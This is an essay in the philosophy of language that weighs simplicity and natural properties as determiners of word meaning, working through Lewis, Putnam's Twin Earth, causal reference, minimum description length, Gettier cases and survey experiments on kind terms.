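Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis held reference magnetism, because the best-known statement of it is a toy theory. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, takes him to have defended a version of global descriptivism, the theory that an interpretation is correct if it makes the speakers' whole theory true. Schwarz argues that naturalness plays only a very limited role in Lewis's account of meaning. According to Drobňák, Schwarz and Weatherson think that Lewis used naturalness mainly to determine what people think, and that it affects what their words mean only through their thoughts. Sider reads Lewis as saying that naturalness, together with use, directly helps determine what words mean. Williams reads him as saying that the correct interpretation is the simplest theory of the language that fits the data, and that natural referents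 matter because they make such a theory shorter.

In 1984 Lewis wrote that he was following Putnam in discussing language, and that it would be better to begin with beliefs and desires, which supports Schwarz and Weatherson on where to start. But he added that this would probably move the problem rather than avoid it, and in 1983 he had already used naturalness to solve the problem for beliefs and desires.

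The order matters for the teacher who has "provided the egg" in mind but gives only traditional families as examples. If naturalness worked directly on those examples, her word might mean "gave birth", and she would be wrong about its meaning. If it works first on her thoughts, the evidence includes everything she would say and do about egg donors and surrogates. That evidence strongly favors "provided the egg", so her word means what she thinks it means. But her pupil, who has only the examples, can then no longer work out the correct extension just by ranking the rules that fit them.

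### Three repairs

Williams considers three ways to keep the balancing rule without defining shoes in terms of microphysics.

The first response is to say that biology, geology and other sciences have perfectly natural properties of their own. Definitions then become shorter, and defining "provided the egg" might take only a few biological terms. But this doesn't explain how to define artifacts or moral terms. If the list of perfectly natural properties grows to include beliefs, or even reference, the theory no longer explains meaning in terms of something else.

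Another option is to treat "more natural than" as basic and stop measuring definitions. "Green" is then more natural than "grue", and nothing further explains why. But interpretations assign referents to many words at once, and comparing them word by word can go in a circle. Suppose that interpretations X, Y and Z rank as follows:

| Word | Most natural referent | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
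| "rock" | X | Y | Z |
| "tree" | Y | Z | X |
| "human" | Z | X | Y |

Suppose we compare three interpretations of the same three words by the naturalness of the meanings they assign. X beats Y on two of the words, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. If we had definition lengths, we could add them up for each interpretation and compare the totals. Without them, it is unclear what would make one interpretation best.

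Williams calls the last option parochial eligibility. It measures the simplicity of definitions in a language that people actually speak, such as English, so "shoe" is as simple as anything can be. But Williams asks why the language should be English rather than French or Mandarin. If French speakers use "vert" for a range of colors slightly bluer than green, the English measure would favor interpreting their word as green, which is wrong. It would also be a poor guide to what aliens mean if English has no words for their surroundings.

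This option works best when the people who use the word also supply the language. It then resembles the way the pupil uses a sense of similarity he shares with his teacher, and it fits the evidential reading well. But it requires giving up premise 1, and it leaves Johnson and Calvert tied.

### Why natural properties should attract words

Even if natural properties exist, one can ask why words should refer to them. Williams points out that Lewis's theory implies that what an ancient Roman meant depended partly on charge and mass, which no Roman knew about. The simplest answer is that a theory is credible if it gives the right results about what words mean, even if it doesn't explain why its rule is the right one.

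Williams tests this answer with an imaginary rival who replaces every natural property with its swapped counterpart, as in the example of partners, and measures simplicity in terms of those counterparts. The rival's theory assigns strange referents to words but gives every sentence the same truth conditions as Lewis's. Hartry Field had made a similar point about causal theories of reference and concluded that the choice of theory was a convention, like driving on the left or the right. Williams adds that some conventions are better than others. A rule that everyone must change sides at midday could work, but one stopped watch would cause chaos. The rival theory looks needlessly complicated in the same way, although this judgment relies on measuring simplicity in natural terms.

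Sider defends those terms by arguing that inquiry aims both at believing truths and at thinking in concepts that match the structure of the world, so natural terms are the right ones for comparing theories. Shamik Dasgupta replies with an invented ranking called "graturalness", by which grue scores higher than green. He asks why matching the naturalness ranking is valuable and matching this one isn't, which is Goodman's puzzle applied to rankings instead of colors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly any claim about what is valuable for its own sake could meet Dasgupta's demand for an explanation.

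Williams's rival poses no problem for new cases, because the rival and Lewis agree about which sentences are true, including "Crispina is the mother". A ranking like Dasgupta's is a more serious problem because it can change which extension is simplest. Of the answers considered here, only Sider's would exclude such a ranking, and it requires accepting that some concepts are objectively privileged over others.

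### Compression without natural properties

Many philosophers who like Lewis's theory of laws would prefer to do without natural properties, partly because it is unclear how anyone could recognize them. Bas van Fraassen imagined that scientists have the best possible theory in natural terms, and a newcomer then produces a simpler, more informative one in unnatural terms. The scientists would surely welcome it, but on Lewis's account they would be moving away from the true laws. Lewis's defenders reply that the mere possibility of such a mistake doesn't show that scientists can't know the laws. If natural properties are also the easiest to refer to, the mistake would be unusual.

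Wheeler proposes to replace naturalness with compression. A theory is simple if it allows a short description of the data, and algorithmic information theory, which measures descriptions by program length, can compare theories in different languages. He concedes that the invariance theorem isn't enough for this, because it only limits the difference in length between languages to a constant, which can be arbitrarily large. His solution is for a scientist to compare the length of her own theory, as a description of her data, with the combined length of her rival's theory and a program that translates it into her language. If the rival's total is smaller, she has to admit by her own standards that the rival theory is better.

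This works when the difference between the theories is larger than the translation program, as it may be for a law that summarizes centuries of astronomical data, but it fails for grue. In the earlier example, the green rule took 40 bits on the ordinary machine and the grue-like rule took 60. On the rigged machine, the green rule took 41 bits, including one for translation, and the grue-like rule took 1. A user of the ordinary machine who applies Wheeler's test keeps the green rule, because translating from the rigged machine means writing out the grue-like rule in full. A user of the rigged machine keeps the grue-like rule, because 1 is less than 41. The additive constant that Wheeler set out to overcome is still large enough for the two users to keep different rules.

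Wheeler says that when theories tie, scientists can ask which one fits better with other theories they accept. He is writing about laws of nature, where there are many such theories, but the table of mothers has only short rules and four labeled cases. Someone who starts with "gave birth" has a one-feature rule, and to adopt "provided the egg" she would have to add a definition at least as long as that rule. The same is true in reverse for someone who starts with "provided the egg". Each can apply Wheeler's test correctly and keep her own rule, so they will still disagree about who the mother is.

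## Reference fixed by causal history

Premise 4 connects simplicity with correctness. Many philosophers of language would reject it, because they think a word applies to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced the word and passed it on. On their view, a simpler rule could fit everything those people said and still be wrong.

Kripke argued for this view in lectures in 1970, beginning with names. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after him, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If a name referred to the person who best fits what speakers say, these people would be talking about Dedekind without knowing it. Kripke thought they are talking about Peano and have a false belief about him. Peano's parents gave him the name, other people learned it from them, and so on down to today's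 students. Each person who learns the name intends to use it for the same man as the person they learned it from.

Naming a kind takes one more step than naming an individual. Schloeder explains in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that someone who names a child picks out the child, but someone who names gold picks out a few pieces of metal and means the kind they belong to. The word then applies to everything with the same inner constitution as those pieces, which for gold turned out to be atomic number 79. Philosophers call this naming a "baptism", though for most words the term is a metaphor for however the word came into use.

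### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its oceans and lakes isn't H2O. The liquid has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ, but nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. People there speak English and call it "water".

In 1750, before anyone knew that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, a typical English speaker on Earth might have said that water is the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes. That description sums up past use about as briefly as his vocabulary allowed. XYZ fits it too, so if the simplest extension is the correct one, XYZ is water. Putnam held that XYZ isn't water and wasn't in 1750 either. On his view, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that people on Earth had been calling "water", such as the contents of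 Lake Michigan. If the speaker had been offered a glass of XYZ, he could have called it water, but he would have been mistaken. Later chemists could have shown him his mistake without changing the meaning of the word.

A man on Earth could have an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings, but his word "water" would apply to H2O and his duplicate's would apply to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

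The Twin Earth case is a serious problem for a simplicity proposal that starts from what speakers think and say, because speakers on Earth and Twin Earth think and say the same things. It is less serious if the record of past use consists of the liquids they called "water", since "H2O" then fits the record on Earth but not the one on Twin Earth. "H2O" may even be the simplest candidate on Earth if natural properties supply the vocabulary, because a water molecule has a short physical definition, while a definition of "drinkable" would have to describe the human body. Lewis and Putnam can therefore agree that "water" on Earth refers to H2O, though for different reasons.

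Putnam's reason concerns what speakers intend. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, a longer version of the same paper, he imagined a piece of metal that a modern chemist could distinguish from gold but Archimedes could not. Archimedes would have called it gold. But Putnam thought he would have agreed that it wasn't gold if he had watched someone melt it, seen it separate into two metals, and been told that its structure differed from that of his other gold. In that case, he already meant "gold" to apply according to hidden structure, and people who correct his label are still talking about the same thing. However, this argument makes the causal account depend on speakers' intentions, and some words may not come with any such intention.

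A speaker's word can also get its reference through contact with other people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he relied on people who could. He called this the division of linguistic labor. Anyone compiling the past use of "elm" would need the experts' labels, because Putnam's own would barely help distinguish elms from beeches.

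### Jade, heavy water and lead

Putnam did not think that a single hidden structure always determines what a word applies to. "Jade" applies to two minerals with the same texture: jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminum, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he wrote, it would have been correct to say that there were two kinds of water. If the liquids in the lakes had shared only their appearance, appearance would have determined what counted as water.

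The history of jade fits Putnam's view less well. Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a review of a book by the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, describes how Chinese speakers extended their word for nephrite to jadeite. This was close to a real Twin Earth case, because the new mineral looked like nephrite but had a different structure. If Putnam was right, they should have refused to call it jade, but they accepted it after debating the matter for some time. LaPorte thinks either choice would have been permissible. He points out that people extended "topaz", once a word for a yellow stone, to blue stones with basically the same structure, but did not extend "ruby" to stones that differ from rubies only in color. A causal theorist can reply that Chinese speakers changed the meaning of their word, but then needs evidence for the change besides the theory.

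LaPorte makes a similar claim about heavy water, in which each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron. His example, described in *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi, 2012), is an imaginary planet called Deuterium Earth with an ocean of this liquid. He concludes that the word "water" was vague and that people made it more precise by including heavy water, rather than discovering that heavy water was a kind of water. Massimi disputes this account. The formula H2O covers heavy water only if neutrons don't matter, and nobody in 1750 knew about neutrons.

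Schloeder discusses a documented case from chemistry. In 1913, the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that substances with identical chemical behavior could differ in atomic weight. A decay product of radium, then called Radium G, was chemically inseparable from lead, but its calculated weight was 206, while the official figure for lead was 207.1. Soddy wrote that such products should count as lead. His colleague Alexander Russell had suggested that Radium G was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead. Chemists spoke both ways for about a decade, and Schloeder finds no trace of a debate about which was right. He infers that the earlier meaning of "lead" left the question open. If the word had already applied to everything with lead's atomic number, Russell would have been wrong about a fact, and chemists should have cared.

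A defender of the causal account might say that the word had a definite extension but chemists had more pressing concerns, such as keeping the periodic table orderly. Schloeder answers that if they had sided with Russell for such a reason, they would have been redefining a word to get rid of an inconvenient fact, which is bad science. This answer is persuasive but not conclusive. The chemists made the choice that is correct on the causal account, so the argument works only if we judge that the other choice would have been just as good.

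He applies the same reasoning to "mother". The women people first called mothers had both provided the egg and given birth. If the word stands for the two relations together, neither Anna Johnson nor Crispina Calvert was the mother, and if one relation is enough, both were. In the toy table, these rules are "A and not C" and "A or C", two more of the sixteen extensions that fit past use. Neither rule would have given the California court its one natural mother. A causal theorist may say that "mother" never had a baptism and got its meaning from a description, but then causal history no longer helps settle the dispute.

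### Madagascar and the islanders

A chain of speakers can also lead back to the wrong thing. In 1973 the British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar". As he told the story, it was once a name for part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo misunderstood it as a name for the island. Polo meant to use the word as other people did, and so did those who learned it from him, so the chain leads back to the mainland, even though "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

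Kripke replied that speakers today intend to refer to the island, and that this overrides their intention to use the name as earlier speakers did. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, and for this name that source has been the island for centuries. Both accounts give the right answer about the modern name, but they let later use outweigh the original contact and don't determine exactly when the reference changed.

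In 1982 the American philosopher Mark Wilson described a case in which nobody misunderstands anything. The inhabitants of an isolated island have only ever applied their word "bird" to birds. Then an airplane arrives. If they first see it in the air, they call it a great silver bird and count airplanes as birds from then on. If they first find it crashed in the jungle, with people living in it, they call it a great silver house, and when they later see airplanes fly, they deny that these are birds. Either way, they think they are using "bird" as they always have.

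The islanders' history before the airplane and the simplest rule that fits their past use are the same in both versions, so neither can explain why the word ends up with different extensions. One could say that "bird" had no definite application to airplanes until the islanders saw one. Temporal externalists say instead that later events help determine what a word meant earlier, so the islanders are right in both versions. On their view, what "mother" meant in 1990 may depend on what courts and speakers did afterward. That could be true, but a judge who has to decide before those later events can't use it as a guide.

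### The qua problem

Pointing at a sample does not alone settle which kind a word refers to. A cat is also a feline, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, so "that kind of thing" could refer to any of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as", because the speaker has to name the sample as a member of one kind rather than another.

Gold is a harder case because it has only one stable isotope. The atoms in natural gold all have 79 protons and 118 neutrons, so "has 79 protons" and "has 79 protons and 118 neutrons" agree on every piece of natural gold and disagree about the unstable isotopes that physicists make in laboratories. Speakers' contact with gold was the same whichever property the word stood for, so the causal account still has to choose among rules that fit past use, which it had seemed to avoid.

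One response is to add some description to the baptism. In Stanford and Kitcher's account, as Schloeder presents it, a community associates a kind word with samples, foils (things the word is not meant to cover) and a few properties. Every sample has all of these properties, and each foil lacks at least one. The word applies to things with the inner constitution that helps to cause those properties in every sample and is absent from the foils. For gold, the properties might be softness and ductility, and the constitution is atomic number 79. This narrows the choice considerably but brings back some of the description that Kripke wanted to avoid.

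Reinikainen, whom Schloeder also discusses, thinks no description is necessary. He looks for a "super-explanatory" property of the sample, one that explains many of its other properties and why they occur together. Water's molecular structure, for example, explains its boiling point, freezing point and power as a solvent. Being a cat explains a cat's whiskers and hunting better than being an animal does, so someone who points at a cat and says "that is a cat" names cats rather than animals in general.

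Explanatory power and simplicity seem to be linked, since a property that explains many others also allows a short description of the samples, but the shortest rule need not be the most explanatory. Suppose that XYZ contains an element that no other liquid on Twin Earth contains. "Liquid containing that element" would then fit all past use there and be much shorter than the full formula. It would also apply to a quite different liquid that someone later made with the same element. Reinikainen can exclude the new liquid because the element alone doesn't explain how XYZ behaves. But he has to say what makes one explanation better than another, and a defender of simplicity will answer that simplicity is part of it.

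A more direct solution is to take "that kind" to mean the most natural kind that the samples share. A causal theorist who accepts this has adopted part of Lewis's theory, because causal contact then provides only the samples, and naturalness determines the extension. Schloeder mentions this option but considers reference magnetism a strained notion.

Even the verdict that XYZ on Twin Earth is not water needs an extra assumption. Haukioja separates three claims: that water is whatever is the same substance as the sample, that the sample is H2O, and that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. The causal theory may supply the first, and chemistry supplies the second. The third comes from neither, and without it XYZ might still be the same substance as water.

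Some philosophers would defend it by saying that nature has exactly one right set of kinds. *Externalism without Essentialism* describes a strong form of this realism, in which kinds don't depend on anyone's interests, and two kinds can overlap only if one contains the other. The qua problem would then be a matter of choosing a level, such as cat, mammal or animal. Putnam held a weaker view, that two liquids are the same if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Structure normally matters most, but someone who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water.

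If Putnam is right, causal history and simplicity are not enough to settle how to extend a word, because people's purposes help to determine what counts as the same kind. *Johnson v. Calvert* fits this view fairly well. The child resembles one woman because she provided the egg, while another can nurse the child because she was pregnant. Whether the egg or the pregnancy matters more depends on why someone is asking who the mother is.

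### How people extend kind words

Putnam's argument relies on what ordinary speakers would accept, and researchers can test this. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each a Twin Earth story about water, gold or tigers. In half the stories, the thing on Twin Earth looked and behaved like its counterpart on Earth but had a different inner makeup. In the rest, its appearance differed too. Participants could say it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it wasn't, or that there was a sense in which it was and a sense in which it ultimately wasn't. The analysis covered the 391 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly.

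| Story | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of people who read about a liquid just like water gave Putnam's answer. In another experiment, 456 people rated how strongly they agreed that the thing belonged to the kind. They agreed more in a legal setting, such as a town rule against filling home pools with water without approval, than in a scientific one, such as a university having to supply water for practical tests. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people probably have two criteria for such words, one based on appearance and the other on deeper causes, and that context affects which they use.

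The option that mentions two senses may have attracted people who were unsure. When Tobia and colleagues asked a separate group to rate each half of that option on a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.73 for "is" and 4.39 for "is not", barely above the midpoint. Other experiments have had conflicting results. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found that people's judgments depend on both appearance and underlying nature, and vary by degree with how similar a new sample is to familiar ones. But *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested cases like Putnam's on 600 people, using three types of question, and did not find the two extensions that the ambiguity view predicts. Its results were consistent with underlying structure being the only criterion.

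Such surveys can't refute the causal account on their own. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, describes it as the view that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help to determine reference, so a majority could be wrong about a new liquid. But a defender who appeals to what Archimedes would have said can't dismiss what people say now. If context affects which criterion people use, predicting their answer about XYZ requires knowing why they were asking, as well as a list of past cases.

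A related debate is whether the words of language models, AI systems trained to predict text, refer to things in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that they may, because the text a model learned from has a history that connects it to those things. They compare the model to a speaker named Lucy, whose only belief about Peano is false but who can still refer to him because she learned his name from people who used it for him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Lucy can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so her case doesn't show that a system without such intentions can refer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks a causal connection alone is too easy to have, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods would have one.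 He favors a mixed view, in which the reference of names depends mainly on chains of speakers and that of color words on how the model represents colors internally. Even if a model inherits the reference of "water" from human writers, it may still classify a new liquid by appearance, and it would then be wrong about XYZ for the same reason as the English speaker in 1750.

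## Mistakes in past use

People once called whales fish. In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) thinks they were saying something false, not using "fish" in a different sense. If so, a rule that fits everything they said about fish is wrong. This is a problem for premise 3, that past use is accurate enough. A candidate could be allowed to contradict a few labels, but then something has to determine which ones to ignore.

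Simplicity seems like a good way to identify mistakes in past use. If a short rule fits 970 of 1,000 labels and only a very long one fits them all, the other 30 are probably mistakes. Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea.

### A rule and a list of exceptions

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have descriptions of 1,000 animals, but only Alice knows how people labeled them. She can send Bob the labels in two parts: a rule for sorting the animals, and then a list of the labels that the rule gets wrong. Her message has the length

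L(rule) + L(data given rule)

The rule and the list together form a two-part code. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, the best rule is the one that makes their total length shortest, so a longer rule has to shorten the list by more than it adds. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) describes the principle as a practical, computable approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

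Suppose the labels are "fish" and "not fish", and people got 30 of them wrong. There are about 2^191 ways to choose 30 animals from 1,000, so Alice needs about 191 bits to tell Bob which labels to reverse. (*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* measures the second part in the same way, by counting the possible choices. Alice also needs a few bits to say that there are 30.)

If the mistakes are random, she can hardly do better. There are fewer than 2^171 messages shorter than 171 bits, so only about one in a million sets of 30 animals could have a description that short. No short rule can account for the mistakes, so they stay on the list.

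Now suppose that the 30 animals are all the dolphins in the record, and that people called every one of them a fish. Alice can add "and dolphins" to her rule. If this clause takes 25 bits, replacing the 191-bit list with it saves 166 bits.

Only one of the two kinds of mistake affects new cases. A list of random mistakes includes only animals that people have already labeled, so it doesn't affect new ones, even if Alice counts it as part of the rule. But the dolphin clause applies to every dolphin, including those no one has labeled yet.

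A two-part code can reveal the pattern, but not whether the pattern belongs to the concept or to the labelers. People may have used "fish" for a group that includes dolphins, or they may have meant a group that excludes dolphins and been bad at recognizing its members. Alice can send the rule "fish, and dolphins", or she can send the rule "fish" with a note that the labelers get dolphins wrong. Both messages can be the same length.

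A defender of the constitutive reading could decide that every clause that shortens the message is part of the concept. Oddly, whether it was a mistake to call dolphins fish would then depend on how many dolphins were called fish. In a record of 1,000 labels with no other mistakes, listing two dolphins takes about 19 bits, which is less than the clause takes, so calling them fish was a mistake. Listing three takes about 27 bits, which is more than the clause takes, so calling a third dolphin a fish would make all three labels correct.

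Collecting more labels doesn't help if people keep making the same mistake. Alice has to write a clause only once, but a list of exceptions grows with each mistake. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that, as the data grow, a two-part code comes to behave like whichever available code compresses them most. If everyone always calls dolphins fish, that code will include a clause that counts dolphins as fish.

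Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, study a learner who always looks for the shortest description of the language it hears. They show that, given enough input, such a learner can produce language that is very probably indistinguishable from what it has heard. This implies that the learner will also pick up other speakers' regular mistakes. Their separate result about judging which sentences are grammatical assumes input without errors, though they say that an extension to input with errors may be feasible.

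The numbers also depend on the choice of encoding. "And dolphins" takes 25 bits only if the language has a convenient way to refer to dolphins. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out a similar problem for neural networks, whose rules consist of large sets of numbers. The precision chosen for writing down those numbers affects the trade-off between a longer rule and a better fit.

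### An adder who forgets to carry

People who regularly forget to carry are a problem for the view that speakers mean whatever they are disposed to say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman with this habit answers "28" to 19 + 19. She adds 9 and 9, writes 8, forgets the 1, and then adds 1 and 1. Her answers fit a function we could call addition without carrying.

A two-part code, which counts the bits needed to state a function and to list the exceptions to it, makes the problem worse. Alice never carries, so she will get about 45% of two-digit sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more. In a record of 1,000 sums, it would take more than 980 bits to list which answers depart from addition. "Add each column and never carry" fits all the answers and is shorter than the school method because it leaves out a step, so fit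 and simplicity both favor the wrong function. A defender can't dismiss her odd answers as departures from the simplest function that fits nearly all of them, because that function is the no-carry rule, which produces the odd answers too.

Jackman has a better account of what makes an answer a mistake. He thinks past use is only presumably correct, and a particular use is a mistake if it conflicts with other, more firmly entrenched use. For example, he might call a raccoon a cat if he sees it far away in poor light. But he would call it a raccoon up close, and he doesn't believe that cats turn into raccoons when people approach, so calling it a cat was a mistake. He thinks Kripke's puzzle misleads people by treating past use like the numbers given in an intelligence test, such as 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, which nobody questions.

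The woman who answers "28" probably uses "plus" in conflicting ways too. If she counts two piles of 19 marbles together, she will get 38. The record has to include what she says about counting, subtraction and change from a shop, as well as her written sums. A rule for "plus" that leaves out carrying may be short, but it makes the rest of the record harder to describe.

This could also help with dolphins, if people who call them fish also say that all fish breathe water. Once they learn that dolphins breathe air, they have to give up one of these beliefs. Jackman has argued elsewhere that a word's meaning depends on which beliefs the speaker would keep after noticing all such conflicts. Some speakers might decide that dolphins aren't fish, and others that some fish breathe air. On this account, the two groups could have meant different things by "fish" even if they had applied the word to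 the same animals in the past. The account distinguishes mistakes from correct uses by the speakers' own corrections, not by the length of the rule.

### Fodor's disjunction problem

Theories of how thoughts come to be about things face the same difficulty. *Covariance II* describes what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, which holds that a mental symbol stands for whatever property reliably causes people to use it. But if dolphins reliably cause the thought "fish", then the symbol seems to stand for being a fish or a dolphin, and nobody who applies it to a dolphin is mistaken. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the symbol's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a more extreme case, in which both dogs and blows to the head cause a symbol.

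Fodor published a reply in 1987 and refined it in 1990. He held that mistaken uses depend on correct ones but not the other way around, which he called asymmetric dependence. Perhaps dolphins cause the thought "fish" only because they look like trout and tuna, which also cause it. If trout and tuna didn't cause it, dolphins wouldn't either. But if people learned to recognize dolphins and stopped thinking "fish" when they saw one, trout and tuna would still cause the thought.

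The reply works well if people used "fish" to mean trout, tuna and the like. But if they meant any large animal that swims, dolphins and tuna cause the thought in the same way, neither causal link depends on the other, and calling a dolphin a fish is correct. To find out which link, if either, depends on the other, we would have to know how people would react if they learned more about dolphins. We can't learn that from their labels or from the length of a rule that fits the labels.

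### Knowledge as justified true belief

Simplicity can also lead people to throw out good labels. Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases that seem to refute this definition, and others have added many more. In an example Turri adapts in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, Mary looks into her living room, sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is home. The man is her husband's brother, whom she had no reason to think was in the country. But her husband is home, asleep in another chair where she can't see him. Mary's belief is true and justified, yet nearly all epistemologists say she doesn't know that he is home.

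Weatherson uses reference magnetism to argue that Mary might have knowledge after all. The old definition of knowledge contradicts people's verdicts about cases like hers, but it is short and built from concepts that matter elsewhere in philosophy. Its rivals fit the verdicts better but are usually longer. He concludes that the old definition could still strike the best balance between fit and naturalness, though he thinks this is perhaps unlikely.

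Weatherson points out that people already correct one another's use in this way. Gilbert Ryle thought that ordinary head-scratching is neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it would be odd to call it either. Paul Grice explained that we usually mention whether an act was voluntary only when something about it seems suspect. This explains why calling head-scratching voluntary sounds odd even if it is true, so "voluntary" can have a simpler meaning that covers it. Weatherson also says that people could have discovered they were wrong to call whales fish without learning anything new about whales. They only needed to learn that living in water wasn't the most important thing the other fish had in common.

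This gives a way to attribute the dolphin clause to the labelers. The group without dolphins is more natural, so calling dolphins fish was a mistake, even though a clause for them would save 166 bits. But this requires naturalness to count for more than the bits saved, and Weatherson doesn't say how much more.

One objection is that a philosopher who persuades people to say "Mary knows" has only changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson replies that a change in use doesn't always change meaning. If a child says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we suspect that his political views are wrong, but if he says it is fair that dreams are purple, we suspect that he means something else by "fair". Weatherson thinks there are few natural properties near our use of "know", so people can change their use a good deal without bringing it closer to a different natural property.

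Other critics accept Weatherson's method but doubt his result. Peter Klein suggested to him that cases like Mary's reveal two kinds of justified true belief. In one kind, the belief is justified partly because it is true, while in the other, its truth and justification merely coincide. Justified true belief would then be a mixture of two largely unrelated properties, and not very natural. Weatherson grants that this argument is compelling at first sight.

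Turri argues that another definition does better by Weatherson's own standards. This definition adds the condition that nothing defeats the person's justification, meaning roughly that no fact she is missing would undermine her reasons. It gives the usual verdict about Mary, and Turri says it is more systematic because it connects knowledge with one more important concept. That standard seems too generous, because adding any condition that uses an important concept would make a definition more systematic in this sense. A defender of the old definition can also reasonably ask how much the extra length counts against the new one.

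It may also be too hard to tell which definition is more natural. Weinberg and Crowley (*Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, 2009) think philosophers can't generally do this by reflection alone, since nobody has a list of the natural properties. Weinberg later gave the example of comparing justified true belief with true belief produced by a reliable process. It isn't obvious which is more natural, or what kind of research would settle it. This is a serious practical objection, but a rule could be correct even if nobody knew how to apply it.

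### Simple moral theories

Letting theory overrule past use seems more reasonable for moral judgments, because people have made terrible mistakes about right and wrong. Weatherson mentions that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. Because these errors were systematic, a clause permitting slavery would probably shorten the two-part code for a record of moral verdicts from a slaveholding society.

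Mokriski (2020), in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, applies reference magnetism to words like "permissible". He compares three theories:

- Act utilitarianism permits an act if no available alternative would produce more well-being. This is a simple rule, but it conflicts with many moral judgments.
- Rossian pluralism, named after W. D. Ross, recognizes several basic duties that people have to weigh against one another. It fits moral judgments closely, but its definition of a permissible act is long and somewhat arbitrary.
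- Rule utilitarianism judges acts by rules, and judges the rules by how much well-being would result if people generally accepted them. Mokriski thinks it fits nearly as well as pluralism and is nearly as simple as act utilitarianism.

He argues only that rule utilitarianism strikes a better balance than these two rivals. Reference magnetism is appealing here partly because it explains how people with different moral views can disagree. If "permissible" referred to whatever best fit each community's use, two communities with different practices might just be talking about different things. With reference magnetism, both could be referring to the same sufficiently natural property.

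The argument depends on several disputed assumptions. Mokriski assumes that moral properties are identical to properties that science could investigate, such as maximizing happiness. If moral properties are instead fundamental, every moral theory assigns "permissible" a perfectly natural property, and the theories tie on naturalness. They also tie if "permissible" means something like "what an ideal judge would permit", since the length of that definition doesn't depend on what the judge would permit. He also assumes that definitions in ordinary language are usually a good guide to naturalness.

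Even with these assumptions, a preference for simple theories can remove good judgments along with bad ones. It may remove an arbitrary exception that permits slavery, but it may also remove an exception that forbids punishing an innocent person when doing so would produce the most well-being. Act utilitarianism lacks this second exception, and most people think morality should include it. The length of the two exceptions doesn't show which one is a mistake.

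### How noise changes the trade-off

Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, offers a reason that doesn't involve natural properties for taking the old definition of knowledge seriously. His motto is "more noise means simpler curves", where noise is error in the data. Someone fitting a line to unreliable measurements shouldn't make it pass through every point.

A two-part code makes this motto precise. If labelers make random mistakes at a rate ε, each additional label that a rule gets wrong adds log2((1 − ε)/ε) bits to the message. This is about 5 bits when 3% of labels are wrong and 2 bits when 20% are. Adding a 25-bit clause to the rule therefore shortens the message only if the clause corrects at least 5 of these errors in the first case and 13 in the second.

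Weinberg reports a good deal of noise in verdicts about cases like Mary's. People are less likely to deny that someone has knowledge if they have just read about someone with a justified but false belief. In one experiment, participants read a story in which a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty, and his belief was justified but true only by luck. Nearly half later misremembered the word as "knew". Weinberg and two colleagues had earlier found that verdicts differ between cultures, but others who repeated the work did not replicate the finding.

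But Weinberg also says that even a small majority for "she knows" is extremely rare in the standard kinds of case. Random noise can make a majority smaller, but it can't easily produce the same majority repeatedly. Either most people are right about Mary or they share a systematic bias, and the motto doesn't help decide which. Weinberg also argues that such cases are rare and strange, so people may not be good at judging them. This argument is more promising, because a rare kind of case may not justify adding a clause to the definition. He concludes that the question is still open, not that the old definition is correct.

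### Training on wrong labels

Experiments with neural networks show how much the kind of error matters. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) reports that networks trained to recognize handwritten digits still classified more than 90% of new images correctly after 100 random labels were added for every correct one. The random labels are spread across ten digits, so the right digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels for an image and each wrong digit gets about 10. The right label is therefore still the most common. If every error had instead labeled a seven as a one, "one" would have become the most common label for sevens once more than half of those labels were wrong.

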